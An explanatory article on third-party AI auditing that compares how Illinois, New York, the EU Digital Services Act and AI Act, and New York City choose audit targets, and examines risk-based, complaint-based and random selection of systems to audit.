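# Third-party AI auditing: how audit targets are chosen and what the results should legally require

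## What a third-party AI audit is

An audit compares what a company does, or how its product performs, with a standard set in advance. An accountant compares a firm's books with accounting rules, and an organic-farming auditor compares a farm with the federal organic standard. In a third-party AI audit, someone from outside the company compares its AI system, or the company itself, with such a standard. Vendors of hiring software have commissioned these audits for years. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have only recently begun to show outsiders much non-public information. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring the largest of these developers to undergo audits.

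The management-system standards of ISO, the international standards body, share a definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for collecting objective evidence and judging from it how far the thing under audit meets the "audit criteria". ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces this definition. A criterion may be a law, a technical standard or a promise the company has published. A finding is the auditor's recorded conclusion that the company (the auditee) meets or fails a criterion, together with the evidence.

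An audit's findings depend heavily on how its criterion is worded. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across American industries, suggests that an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, rather than whether the platform is biased. A good result on one criterion leaves every other question open. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had collected its images of faces.

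### Evaluations, impact assessments and inspections

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A test showing that a model can find flaws in software is an evaluation, and it becomes audit evidence once somebody asks whether the result breaches a limit the developer had set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a developer says it used in training. The paper defines a frontier audit as one that both verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

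In May 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (METR 2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's agreement rested partly on its own evaluations of the model. Those evaluations alone would have indicated that the model was probably safe, but not whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound.

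Public commitments often blur this difference. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so a company could keep the pledge with model tests alone. Researchers also use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with audits of AI systems beyond the model itself. Fewer than 5% of the 58 referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half specified no explicit auditor role. They conclude that such audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". About two-thirds of the documents only proposed an audit method, and the search ended in November 2024, so the figures are a better guide to research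 than to commercial practice.

An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. It covers how a system might affect people and which trade-offs its designers made, often without a fixed pass mark. Raji and colleagues observe that the company deploying the system usually carries out the assessment.

Third-party audits are harder to distinguish from government inspections. A public agency inspects a company using its own legal powers and can often act on what it finds, whereas a private auditor can only report unless a law or contract attaches consequences to the report. Yet the ISO definition counts government agencies among third-party auditors. Raji and colleagues also group inspections with audits, reasoning that both look for the same defects. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing of frontier AI because governments struggle to hire and keep the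 necessary specialists. They want governments to set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, such as when an AI developer's ethics team reviews a model before release. A second-party audit is done for a customer or other contractual partner. For example, a city buying facial-recognition software may have it tested for racial bias before paying. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the company nor its trading partner. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates, hired the consulting firm ORCAA for this kind of audit.

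The HireVue audit also shows that calling an audit "third-party" guarantees little. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of a single candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue published the results through its own public-relations channels and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading them. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the audited organization selects and pays the auditor, determines the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

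Their argument is about these conditions in combination, and their own survey gives a reason not to extend it further. In six of the ten third-party schemes they tabulate, including the audit of company accounts, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. All six require accreditation, and two also require auditors to rotate. A randomized trial of environmental audits found that payment by the auditee makes audits less accurate, but other rules can offset some of this effect.

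An auditor also needs more than financial independence from the company it audits. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it model access and usage credits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That objection would hold even if every METR report were fair, because Anthropic could still revoke that authority when it disliked a report.

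### The five parts of an audit scheme

Raji and colleagues therefore describe an audit scheme by five design choices instead of by its label. Their survey covers American schemes, and the two that appear below both count as third-party audits.

| Design part | Children's products | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope: who undergoes the audit, and on what questions | Every producer, repeatedly | Every home, repeatedly |
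| Independence: who selects and pays the auditor | The producer, which hires a private auditor | The regulator, which uses public inspectors |
| Auditor privileges: access and legal protection | Laboratory tests | Site visits, clinical records, surveys and interviews |
| Professional standards: rules on method and qualifications | Accreditation required | No accreditation scheme |
| Action after the audit | Recommendations, no public disclosure | Recommendations and public disclosure |

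In an invented example, the AI developer Halden has published a promise to test every model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before any employee uses it. The law requires a yearly audit of every developer of Halden's size, and this year's audit covers only that promise. A public agency assigns the auditor and pays for the audit from a levy on the industry. The auditor may read Halden's test records and logs of internal use, and may interview engineers. The law also protects the auditor from lawsuits over a report made in good faith. Accreditation rules require two people to check each date separately and keep their working papers.

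According to the logs, employees used twelve models during the year. Halden tested nine of them beforehand and the other three between six and twenty days late. The auditor finds that Halden broke its promise and recommends a software lock that keeps employees from using a model until its test result is on file. Halden has sixty days to install the lock or explain in writing why it will not. The agency publishes a summary of the report.

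All twelve models, once tested, scored well below the level that Halden considers dangerous, so an evaluation would have shown no sign of a problem. Suppose that Halden picks the auditor and limits the audit to its four publicly released models, all of which it tested on time. The auditor would accurately report full compliance, but Halden's own staff could have written the same report.

### Product, model or company

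Halden's auditor examined a company's conduct. Other audits examine a deployed product, such as a hiring tool or a hospital diagnostic aid, or a model, the trained system that may be part of thousands of products. The criteria depend on the target. An auditor can check a hiring tool against discrimination law and a model against a limit on dangerous capabilities. For a company, the natural criterion is often its frontier AI framework, which describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

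Audit results for one object, such as a model, do not carry over to another, such as the full system that uses it. Davis and colleagues criticize an audit of skin-cancer classifiers that was presented as covering whole systems but measured only the models, with statistics such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers a model catches). A model with high sensitivity can still mislead doctors in a clinic if, for example, the software that sends it patient records garbles their format. Davis and colleagues also cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

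Testing a model can also miss risks inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer with an employee's access. Brundage and colleagues, who come from some two dozen organizations including Apollo, reach a similar view. They want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as software, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

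### Why outsiders, and by what standard

The usual argument for outside auditors starts with incentives. A developer judges whether its model is safe enough while racing to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Internal auditors also tend to look after the people their employer serves. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers focus more on the officers who use it than on the residents they police.

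Third-party auditors would still be needed if AI companies published more information. Some details could help an attacker and others are commercial secrets, and Anthropic gives both as reasons for letting evaluators see what it will not release. An outsider with such access can compare the public account with the private one. Brinsa (2026) describes an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the unpublished version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with both documents could see how close the estimate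 was to two.

The main doubt about third-party AI auditing is that auditors lack settled standards. In 2022, Raji and colleagues found no clear expectations about what a good algorithmic audit involves or who is qualified to do one. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues still called standards "nascent," with most evaluations run under confidential, one-off contracts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Without a shared standard, two competent auditors can examine the same company and reach different conclusions, and a company can choose the auditor whose method suits it.

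Written standards help, within limits. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after their rules became more specific. Another study they cite found that food inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the same health code, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Very detailed rules can also reduce auditing to box-ticking. Audits can begin before standards are complete, and their findings can help shape those standards. For example, a standard for facial-analysis software drew directly on an outside audit called Gender Shades. In the meantime, auditors can use existing law, where it applies, or the company's own promises. Those promises are already available, but the company writes them, so a developer that promises little will pass easily.

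## Targets set by law: size thresholds and risk categories

The simplest way to choose whom to audit is to set the criteria in a statute, which leaves the auditor no say in the choice. Under universal selection, everyone above a legal threshold or inside a legal category must be audited, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. American rules for children's products and nursing homes work this way, and so do the main AI audit laws. Illinois and the European Union's Digital Services Act select by size, measured in computing power, revenue or users. The EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools select by what a system is used for.

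### Compute and revenue in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit only for a "large frontier developer". This is a company that trains, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

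A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, a model with one trillion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Act also counts compute from later training. A developer that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) exceeds the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

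Developers do this calculation themselves. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The Act requires the statement to include details such as names, addresses and owners, but not compute or revenue figures, though the agency may ask for more. An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois bill also required the agency to publish a list of the developers that had filed and allowed it to charge non-filers $1,000 a day. Such a list shows which companies accept that the Act covers them. A developer that had undercounted its compute would be missing from it, and outsiders would struggle to notice because developers often keep their compute figures secret.

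A company cannot avoid the revenue test by moving a model into a subsidiary with no sales, because the Act adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer. For developers that already qualify, the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" on January 1, 2029, even if it has been selling a model above the compute threshold the whole time. Its audit duty starts 90 days later, on April 1.

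More efficient training methods are a bigger problem for the compute test. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a model that once took 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25, and its developer does not have to have it audited even though it can do all the same things. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can have a similar effect. The Act counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications, but does not mention compute spent on a separate "teacher" model. It also leaves out the compute used to run the model, so a developer can get better answers by letting the model work longer on each question without moving closer to the threshold.

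New York's frontier law has the same compute and revenue thresholds but also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. As chips improve, the same training run can drop below that cost threshold. If its price falls from $120 million to $60 million, the next developer to carry it out falls outside the law. California also uses the compute and revenue thresholds, but Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier law requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

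None of these tests measures danger directly. The Illinois Act's own definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A small laboratory might build a specialized model with that ability using far less than 10^26 operations. The laboratory would not need an audit, and it would not have to report serious incidents, because the Act requires those reports only from developers above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue.

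### Users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act governs online platforms and search engines. Its strictest tier, which includes independent audits, starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each company counts its own users, and the European Commission then designates the service. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026, after all three reported passing the threshold (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 designated services and says the three new ones must comply by January 2027. Designations are public, so anyone can look up which services the strictest tier covers, but this is harder under the Illinois system.

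A service's legal category matters as much as its number of users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that a service legally counts as a search engine if people can use it, at least in principle, to search the whole web. ChatGPT met that definition once it could search the web. The audit duty applies to the search function, for which OpenAI reported 159.1 million users, only part of ChatGPT's total audience. A chatbot with 100 million European users but no web search would probably not count as a search engine.

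User numbers are also a poor measure of the harm a model could do. A developer may sell a powerful model to a few hundred businesses and have almost no users of its own, while a very popular search tool may do little damage. A user threshold makes more sense for the harms that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses, such as the spread of illegal content, because they grow with the size of the audience.

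A designated service can also fall under the AI Act. If an AI system is a designated service or part of one, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act the first step in examining it. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

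An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or its role in a product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A system is also high-risk if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law provides for an outside assessment of that product.

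Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, but in many cases its maker carries out that check. When an outside assessor does it, the assessor is called a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved for the work. The European Commission's online guide *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments divide the assessments between makers and notified bodies as follows.

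| High-risk group | Who assesses | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | A notified body, unless the maker has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | December 2, 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The maker | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Set by machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | August 2, 2028 |

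A company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring exams assesses its own product. A maker of biometric systems must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, if standards do not exist or if it has applied only some of them. Once complete standards are available, it can follow them and do the assessment itself. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

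Product law can also allow self-assessment. Under the European Union amendments, adding high-risk AI to a product does not oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor if the law on that product lets it rely on standards instead. To keep that option, the manufacturer must also apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

The rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later. The amendments postponed both to the dates in the table, mainly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. None of these assessments is compulsory yet.

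A maker can avoid the high-risk category by describing its product differently, because classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which the maker states. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. Under the guidelines, the intended purpose of a general-purpose system marketed for almost any task includes high-risk tasks unless the maker consistently excludes them. A line in the terms of service forbidding use in hiring would not help a maker whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that splitting a system into modules would not avoid the category either. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind courts even in final form.

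Article 6(3) also exempts systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The maker decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasoning. As Cooley (2026) explains, it must still register the system in an EU database, because lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop that duty. Regulators therefore have a list of companies that consider themselves exempt, which Illinois does not require. For products, the amendments narrowed the term "safety component". It would cover software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger, but normally not software that shortens waiting times for the lift.

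The start dates also leave a gap in coverage. If a company sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply at once. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but it gives makers a reason not to change old designs.

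A list of uses also misses dangers that come from a model's general abilities. Being able to plan a cyberattack does not make a model high-risk if its maker does not offer it for any of the listed uses. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025 but does not include assessment by notified bodies.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers only automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city. Such a tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The law has no threshold for compute, revenue or number of employees, so it can cover a simple statistical model in a ten-person office. It covers the most capable general-purpose model only if someone uses that model to screen candidates.

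Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it override conclusions reached in other ways. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. Two companies can buy the same software, but only one will need an audit if its managers give the score more weight. A company can avoid the audit by having a recruiter read every application and treating the score as one factor among several. If the recruiter nearly always follows the score in practice, the risk of discrimination is much the same, but an outsider would have difficulty proving that the recruiter does this.

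The required audit is also narrow. It compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability, so an audit could miss that a tool rejects most applicants over fifty.

### Four systems, four lists

Four invented systems show how far the tests diverge.

- Halden trained its general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $2 billion last year. Its assistant has a web search function with 60 million monthly users in the EU. Halden consistently excludes the uses listed in Annex III.
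- Corvane, a firm of thirty people, sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Employers in New York and Lyon give its score more weight than anything else.
- Portcrest makes face-recognition cameras that pick out banned fans at European stadiums. No complete set of official standards exists for its system.
- Tern, a laboratory of nine people, distilled a biology model from a larger one with 2 × 10^24 operations. The model can give expert-level help in designing a pathogen. Tern earned $1 million last year and sells to a few research groups.

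The table assumes that all the rules are in force and that each system is new to the market.

| System | Illinois | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's assistant | Audit | Audit of the search function | Not high-risk | Not covered |
| Corvane's ranking tool | Not covered | Not covered | High-risk, maker assesses | Audit |
| Portcrest's cameras | Not covered | Not covered | High-risk, notified body assesses | Not covered |
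| Tern's biology model | Not covered | Not covered | Not high-risk | Not covered |

Halden needs two audits, one in Illinois of how it manages catastrophic risk and one in Europe of how it handles the risks of a very large search service. In New York, employers that use Corvane's tool need an outside audit of it, but in Lyon the law leaves the assessment to Corvane. Tern doesn't need an audit, although its model may be the most dangerous of the four.

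Small changes in the facts would alter the lists. If Halden had earned $480 million, Illinois would not require an audit of the same model. If the New York employers gave Corvane's score and an interview equal weight, they would no longer need an audit. But if a company with $10 billion in revenue bought Tern, Illinois would still not require an audit of the biology model, because it would remain far below the compute threshold.

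### Thresholds or categories

The best argument for size thresholds is certainty. A developer can estimate its compute before a training run and read its revenue from its accounts, so it knows well in advance whether to prepare for an audit. Because every company above the threshold is treated the same, officials cannot exempt a favored company or single out a critic. Thresholds are also cheap to administer, since the state does not have to judge how risky each model is, and small firms avoid audit costs that could put them out of business. Because few companies qualify, the scarce specialists who can audit frontier AI can concentrate on them.

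This argument is strongest when danger increases with size. That is plausible for general-purpose models, since the developers that spend the most on training have usually been the first to reach new abilities. The link weakens as other developers learn to reach those abilities for less money, and lowering the threshold is a poor fix. To cover Tern, Illinois would have to cut its compute threshold to about a fiftieth of its current level and drop the revenue test. It would then require audits of many harmless models.

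Categories of use track potential harm to people more closely than size thresholds do. A rejected job applicant suffers the same loss whether the ranking tool came from Corvane or a very large company, and a category covers both tools. Categories also hold up better as technology changes, because a hiring tool stays in the same category however cheap its model becomes. When new uses appear, the European Commission can amend the Annex III list after a yearly review, within limits set by the AI Act. In Illinois, the agency can recommend changes in a yearly report from 2029, but the legislature would have to amend the state's Act.

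Risk categories are much less certain than size thresholds because someone, initially the company, has to decide what a system is for or how much its score matters. Categories can also include more systems than outside assessors can handle. The AI Act lets makers assess their own systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, and the Commission must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it changes that. A category can therefore cover many systems without requiring outside audits of most of them.

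Neither kind of test can replace the other. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which frontier developers to audit for catastrophic risk, provided that lawmakers revise it as training gets cheaper, but it can't identify a biased hiring tool. A list of use categories can cover the hiring tool, but it doesn't easily cover a model that is dangerous because of what it could do for anyone who asks. Neither test would select Tern, because its model is small and has no listed use, so only someone who looked at what the model can do would have a reason to audit it.

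## Targets picked by risk, complaint or chance

A regulator with discretion could audit Tern's biology model, but only after noticing the laboratory and deciding that it mattered more than the other candidates. Suppose a regulator has 200 AI systems on its register and enough specialists to audit ten a year. Auditing them all would take twenty years, and many would have changed or disappeared by then. The regulator therefore has to choose which systems to audit, whether by estimated risk, by complaints and incidents, or at random.

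Raji and colleagues compare how thirteen audit systems select their targets. Three of the thirteen are first-party or second-party audits.

| Selection | Subject of the audit | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Elective | Software quality | The company itself |
| Elective | Compliance with environmental law | The company itself |
| Elective | Suppliers of confectionery | The customer or its contractor |
| Universal | Children's products | Private third party |
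| Universal | Organic farms and businesses | Private third party |
| Universal | Company accounts | Private third party |
| Universal | Greenhouse gas reports in California | Private third party |
| Universal | Nursing homes | Public agency |
| Complaint-based | Aviation safety, after a whistleblower's disclosure | Public agency |
| Complaint-based | Clinical trials | Public agency |
| Risk-based | Medical devices | Private third party |
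| Risk-based and complaint-based | Drugs already on sale | Public agency |
| Random | Telecommunications equipment already on sale | Private third party |

"Elective" means that companies decide whether to have an audit. The environmental scheme gives them a reason to have one, because the federal government reduces or cancels civil penalties for violations that they find and disclose themselves.

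Universal selection is affordable mostly because someone other than the government pays. In four of the five universal schemes, the auditee hires a private auditor. Public agencies have to ration their own inspectors, and in three of the four public schemes, audits start only after a complaint or a sign of risk. Raji and colleagues attribute this to limited regulatory capacity.

Some agencies don't fit a single label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, audits clinical trials routinely and adds audits when someone reports an investigator.

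### A priority score

Under risk-based selection, a regulator ranks the candidates by how much harm an audit of each would probably prevent. A simple score multiplies four quantities and divides the result by the cost:

priority = (chance of a serious defect × size of the harm × chance that the audit finds the defect × chance that someone acts on the finding) ÷ cost of the audit

If acting on a finding removes the whole harm, the score is the average harm prevented per unit of audit effort. In the invented example below, system A helps run a regional power grid and system B screens rental applications for landlords. Harm is in millions of dollars and effort is in weeks of an audit team's time.

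| | System A | System B | System B if landlords and vendor mostly ignore findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Size of the harm | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the audit finds it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that someone acts on it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cost | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Priority | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

B comes first, although a defect in A would do twenty times as much damage. Ten weeks of work is enough for one audit of A, which prevents $8 million of harm on average, or five audits of tools like B, which together prevent $48 million. If people act on only a tenth of the findings about B, A comes first, even though the defect is just as likely and auditors are just as good at finding it. The order changes when the chance of action falls below about 13%.

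If a regulator applied this rule mechanically, a vendor could get off the audit list by ignoring every finding. When the chance of action is low, the regulator would do better to pass its findings to a body that can enforce them, or to ask the legislature for the power to enforce them itself. For system B, raising the chance of action from 0.1 to 0.8 makes each week of auditing eight times as valuable.

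The inputs are also guesses, and they are least reliable for rare disasters. Nobody has a long record of AI failures on power grids, so system A's 2% could easily be 12%, which would tie it with system B. An average can also mislead when one outcome is irreversible, so a regulator might reasonably reserve part of its budget for systems that could cause a catastrophe, whatever their score. Measuring harm in dollars gives less weight to poor victims, because a low-income tenant who is wrongly rejected loses a cheaper apartment.

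Even a regulator with a lot of data can get the ranking wrong. England's Care Quality Commission gave every trust (a body that runs public hospitals) a risk score based on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. When trusts were divided into high-risk and low-risk groups, the division matched the inspectors' verdict in 47.6% of cases, no better than chance. Inspectors gave poor ratings to 39 of the 50 high-risk trusts (78%) and 43 of the 53 low-risk trusts (81%).

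One possible reason is that the tool weighted all the indicators equally, so a whistleblower's report counted no more than the staff flu vaccination rate. The result concerns only one tool, and an earlier English system had some early success. But hospitals produce far more standardized data than AI developers do, so an AI regulator should expect its first risk score to work poorly.

### Complaints and incidents as signals

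Complaints give regulators information about particular systems that general indicators may miss, which changes the estimated chance of a defect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tenant-screening tools have a serious defect. Over a year, people complain about 30 of the 50 defective tools and about 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 125 tools with a complaint, 30 (24%) are defective, compared with 20 (2.3%) of the 875 without one. Most of the tools with a complaint are sound, but they are still almost five times as likely to be defective as a tool picked at random from the full 1,000.

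Evidence from nursing homes fits this pattern. *Nursing home complaints and quality of care* (Stevenson, 2006) analyzed five years of investigated complaints across the United States and found that a home's complaint record predicted the deficiencies found at its later inspections. Homes with more complaints also had fewer nurses and nurse aides. Single complaints are much less reliable. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted more than 50,000 nursing-home complaints in 2009, and state investigators confirmed the complaint and cited a federal deficiency in only 19% of investigations. In a sample of 369 confirmed allegations from 2017, *Consumer Complaints in Nursing Homes* found that 35.2% led to no deficiency. A confirmed complaint is therefore a reason to look at a home, but it is much weaker evidence than an audit finding.

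Pooling many complaints removes some of the noise. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) averaged ninety days of patients' comments from Facebook, Twitter and two feedback sites, and compared the averages with inspections by the same English regulator whose 150 indicators had failed. Inspectors had rated 70 of the 80 hospitals with the worst comments poorly, whereas a random choice of 80 would have included about 58 poorly rated hospitals. But inspecting only the 80 with the worst comments would have missed 119 other poorly rated hospitals, including 16 of the 30 in the lowest category. Some of these misses were unavoidable, since 80 inspections cannot cover 189 poorly rated hospitals.

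People do not complain at equal rates, however. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to report street problems to their city's 311 line. But early complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came, if anything, more often from minority neighborhoods.

Suppose the people affected by a group of screening tools complain only a third as often as in the example above. They complain about 10 of the 50 defective tools and about 32 of the 950 sound ones. A tool that draws a complaint is still 24% likely to be defective (10 of 42). But 40 of the 958 tools without a complaint are defective, which is 4.2% instead of 2.3%, so the absence of complaints is now very weak evidence that a tool is sound. A regulator can allow for this by giving the absence of complaints less weight where people rarely complain, and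 by asking those people directly.

People also can't complain about a system they don't know about. New York City relies on complaints to enforce its hiring-tool law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lets anyone report an employer that used a tool without the required bias audit. But applicants can only do so after learning that software scored their application, and the employers most likely to break the law may be the least likely to tell them.

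In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the Comptroller's figures. The city had received two complaints in two years, and only three of the auditors' twelve test calls reached the right office. City staff checked 32 companies' published audits and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible problems in the same audits. So few complaints in a city that size show that the complaint channel was failing, and are almost no evidence of how many employers complied.

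Complaints can also crowd out routine inspections. In Ohio, complaints about nursing homes rose by 40% between 2016 and 2021, and inspectors later completed fewer than 40% of the required routine inspections on time. Applebaum, Bowblis and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Facility Responses to Growing Consumer Complaints*, describe the complaints as a huge strain on the inspection process. This matters because routine inspections and complaint investigations reveal different things. Across 15,499 homes, Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, found differences between the two that the government's combined star rating concealed. An AI regulator that answered every complaint first might have no auditors left for systems that draw no complaints.

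Employees can give earlier and better-informed warnings than the public. Raji and colleagues note that outside reports work best when they come from well-informed people, as when banks and employers report a taxpayer's income. An engineer who knows that a company skipped a safety test has similarly good information. The Federal Aviation Administration runs an online hotline for its own employees and for staff of the aviation companies it certifies, and an audit office decides which disclosures to investigate. The new Illinois law requires large AI developers to set up protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

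A worried employee may be the only source of warning about a company like Tern. Its few customers have no reason to complain about a model that works well, and an incident report would come only after somebody had misused it.

### Why some audits should be random

A regulator that audits only the systems it suspects can't tell whether its suspicions are accurate. Suppose it oversees 1,000 systems, audits the 100 with the highest risk scores and finds serious defects in 40. It has learned nothing about the other 900. If those have serious defects just as often, the score is useless for choosing targets, but the regulator will keep using it because its audits keep finding defects.

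Now suppose the regulator audits the 70 systems with the highest scores and picks another 30 at random from the remaining 930. It finds 28 defective systems in the first group and three in the second. That 10% rate in the random sample suggests about 93 defective systems among the 930, more than three times the 28 found using the score. If the score had put the average chance of a defect among the 930 at 1%, the regulator would have good reason to revise the score. It could also check whether the three defective systems shared a trait that the score left out, such as frequent updates.

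This year's random audits found three defects, nine fewer than the regulator would have found by auditing the 30 systems next in line by score. The estimate from only 30 audits is also rough, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 20 to 250 defective systems. Even if all 30 had passed, a failure rate approaching 10% would have remained plausible. A small regulator may need to combine several years of random audits to estimate the failure rate with useful precision, provided the systems and the audit criteria have not changed too much in between.

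A regulator can give more dangerous systems a higher chance of selection in the lottery, as long as it knows each system's odds and corrects for them afterwards. A selected system that had a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten systems in the estimate, and one that had a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty. The estimate can't cover systems that had no chance of selection.

Griffiths and colleagues could test the English hospital risk score because the regulator had committed to inspecting every trust and so had also visited those scored as low-risk. A random sample could have provided a similar test for less money. If the regulator had inspected only the trusts scored as high-risk, it would have rated 78% of them poorly and had no reason to doubt its method.

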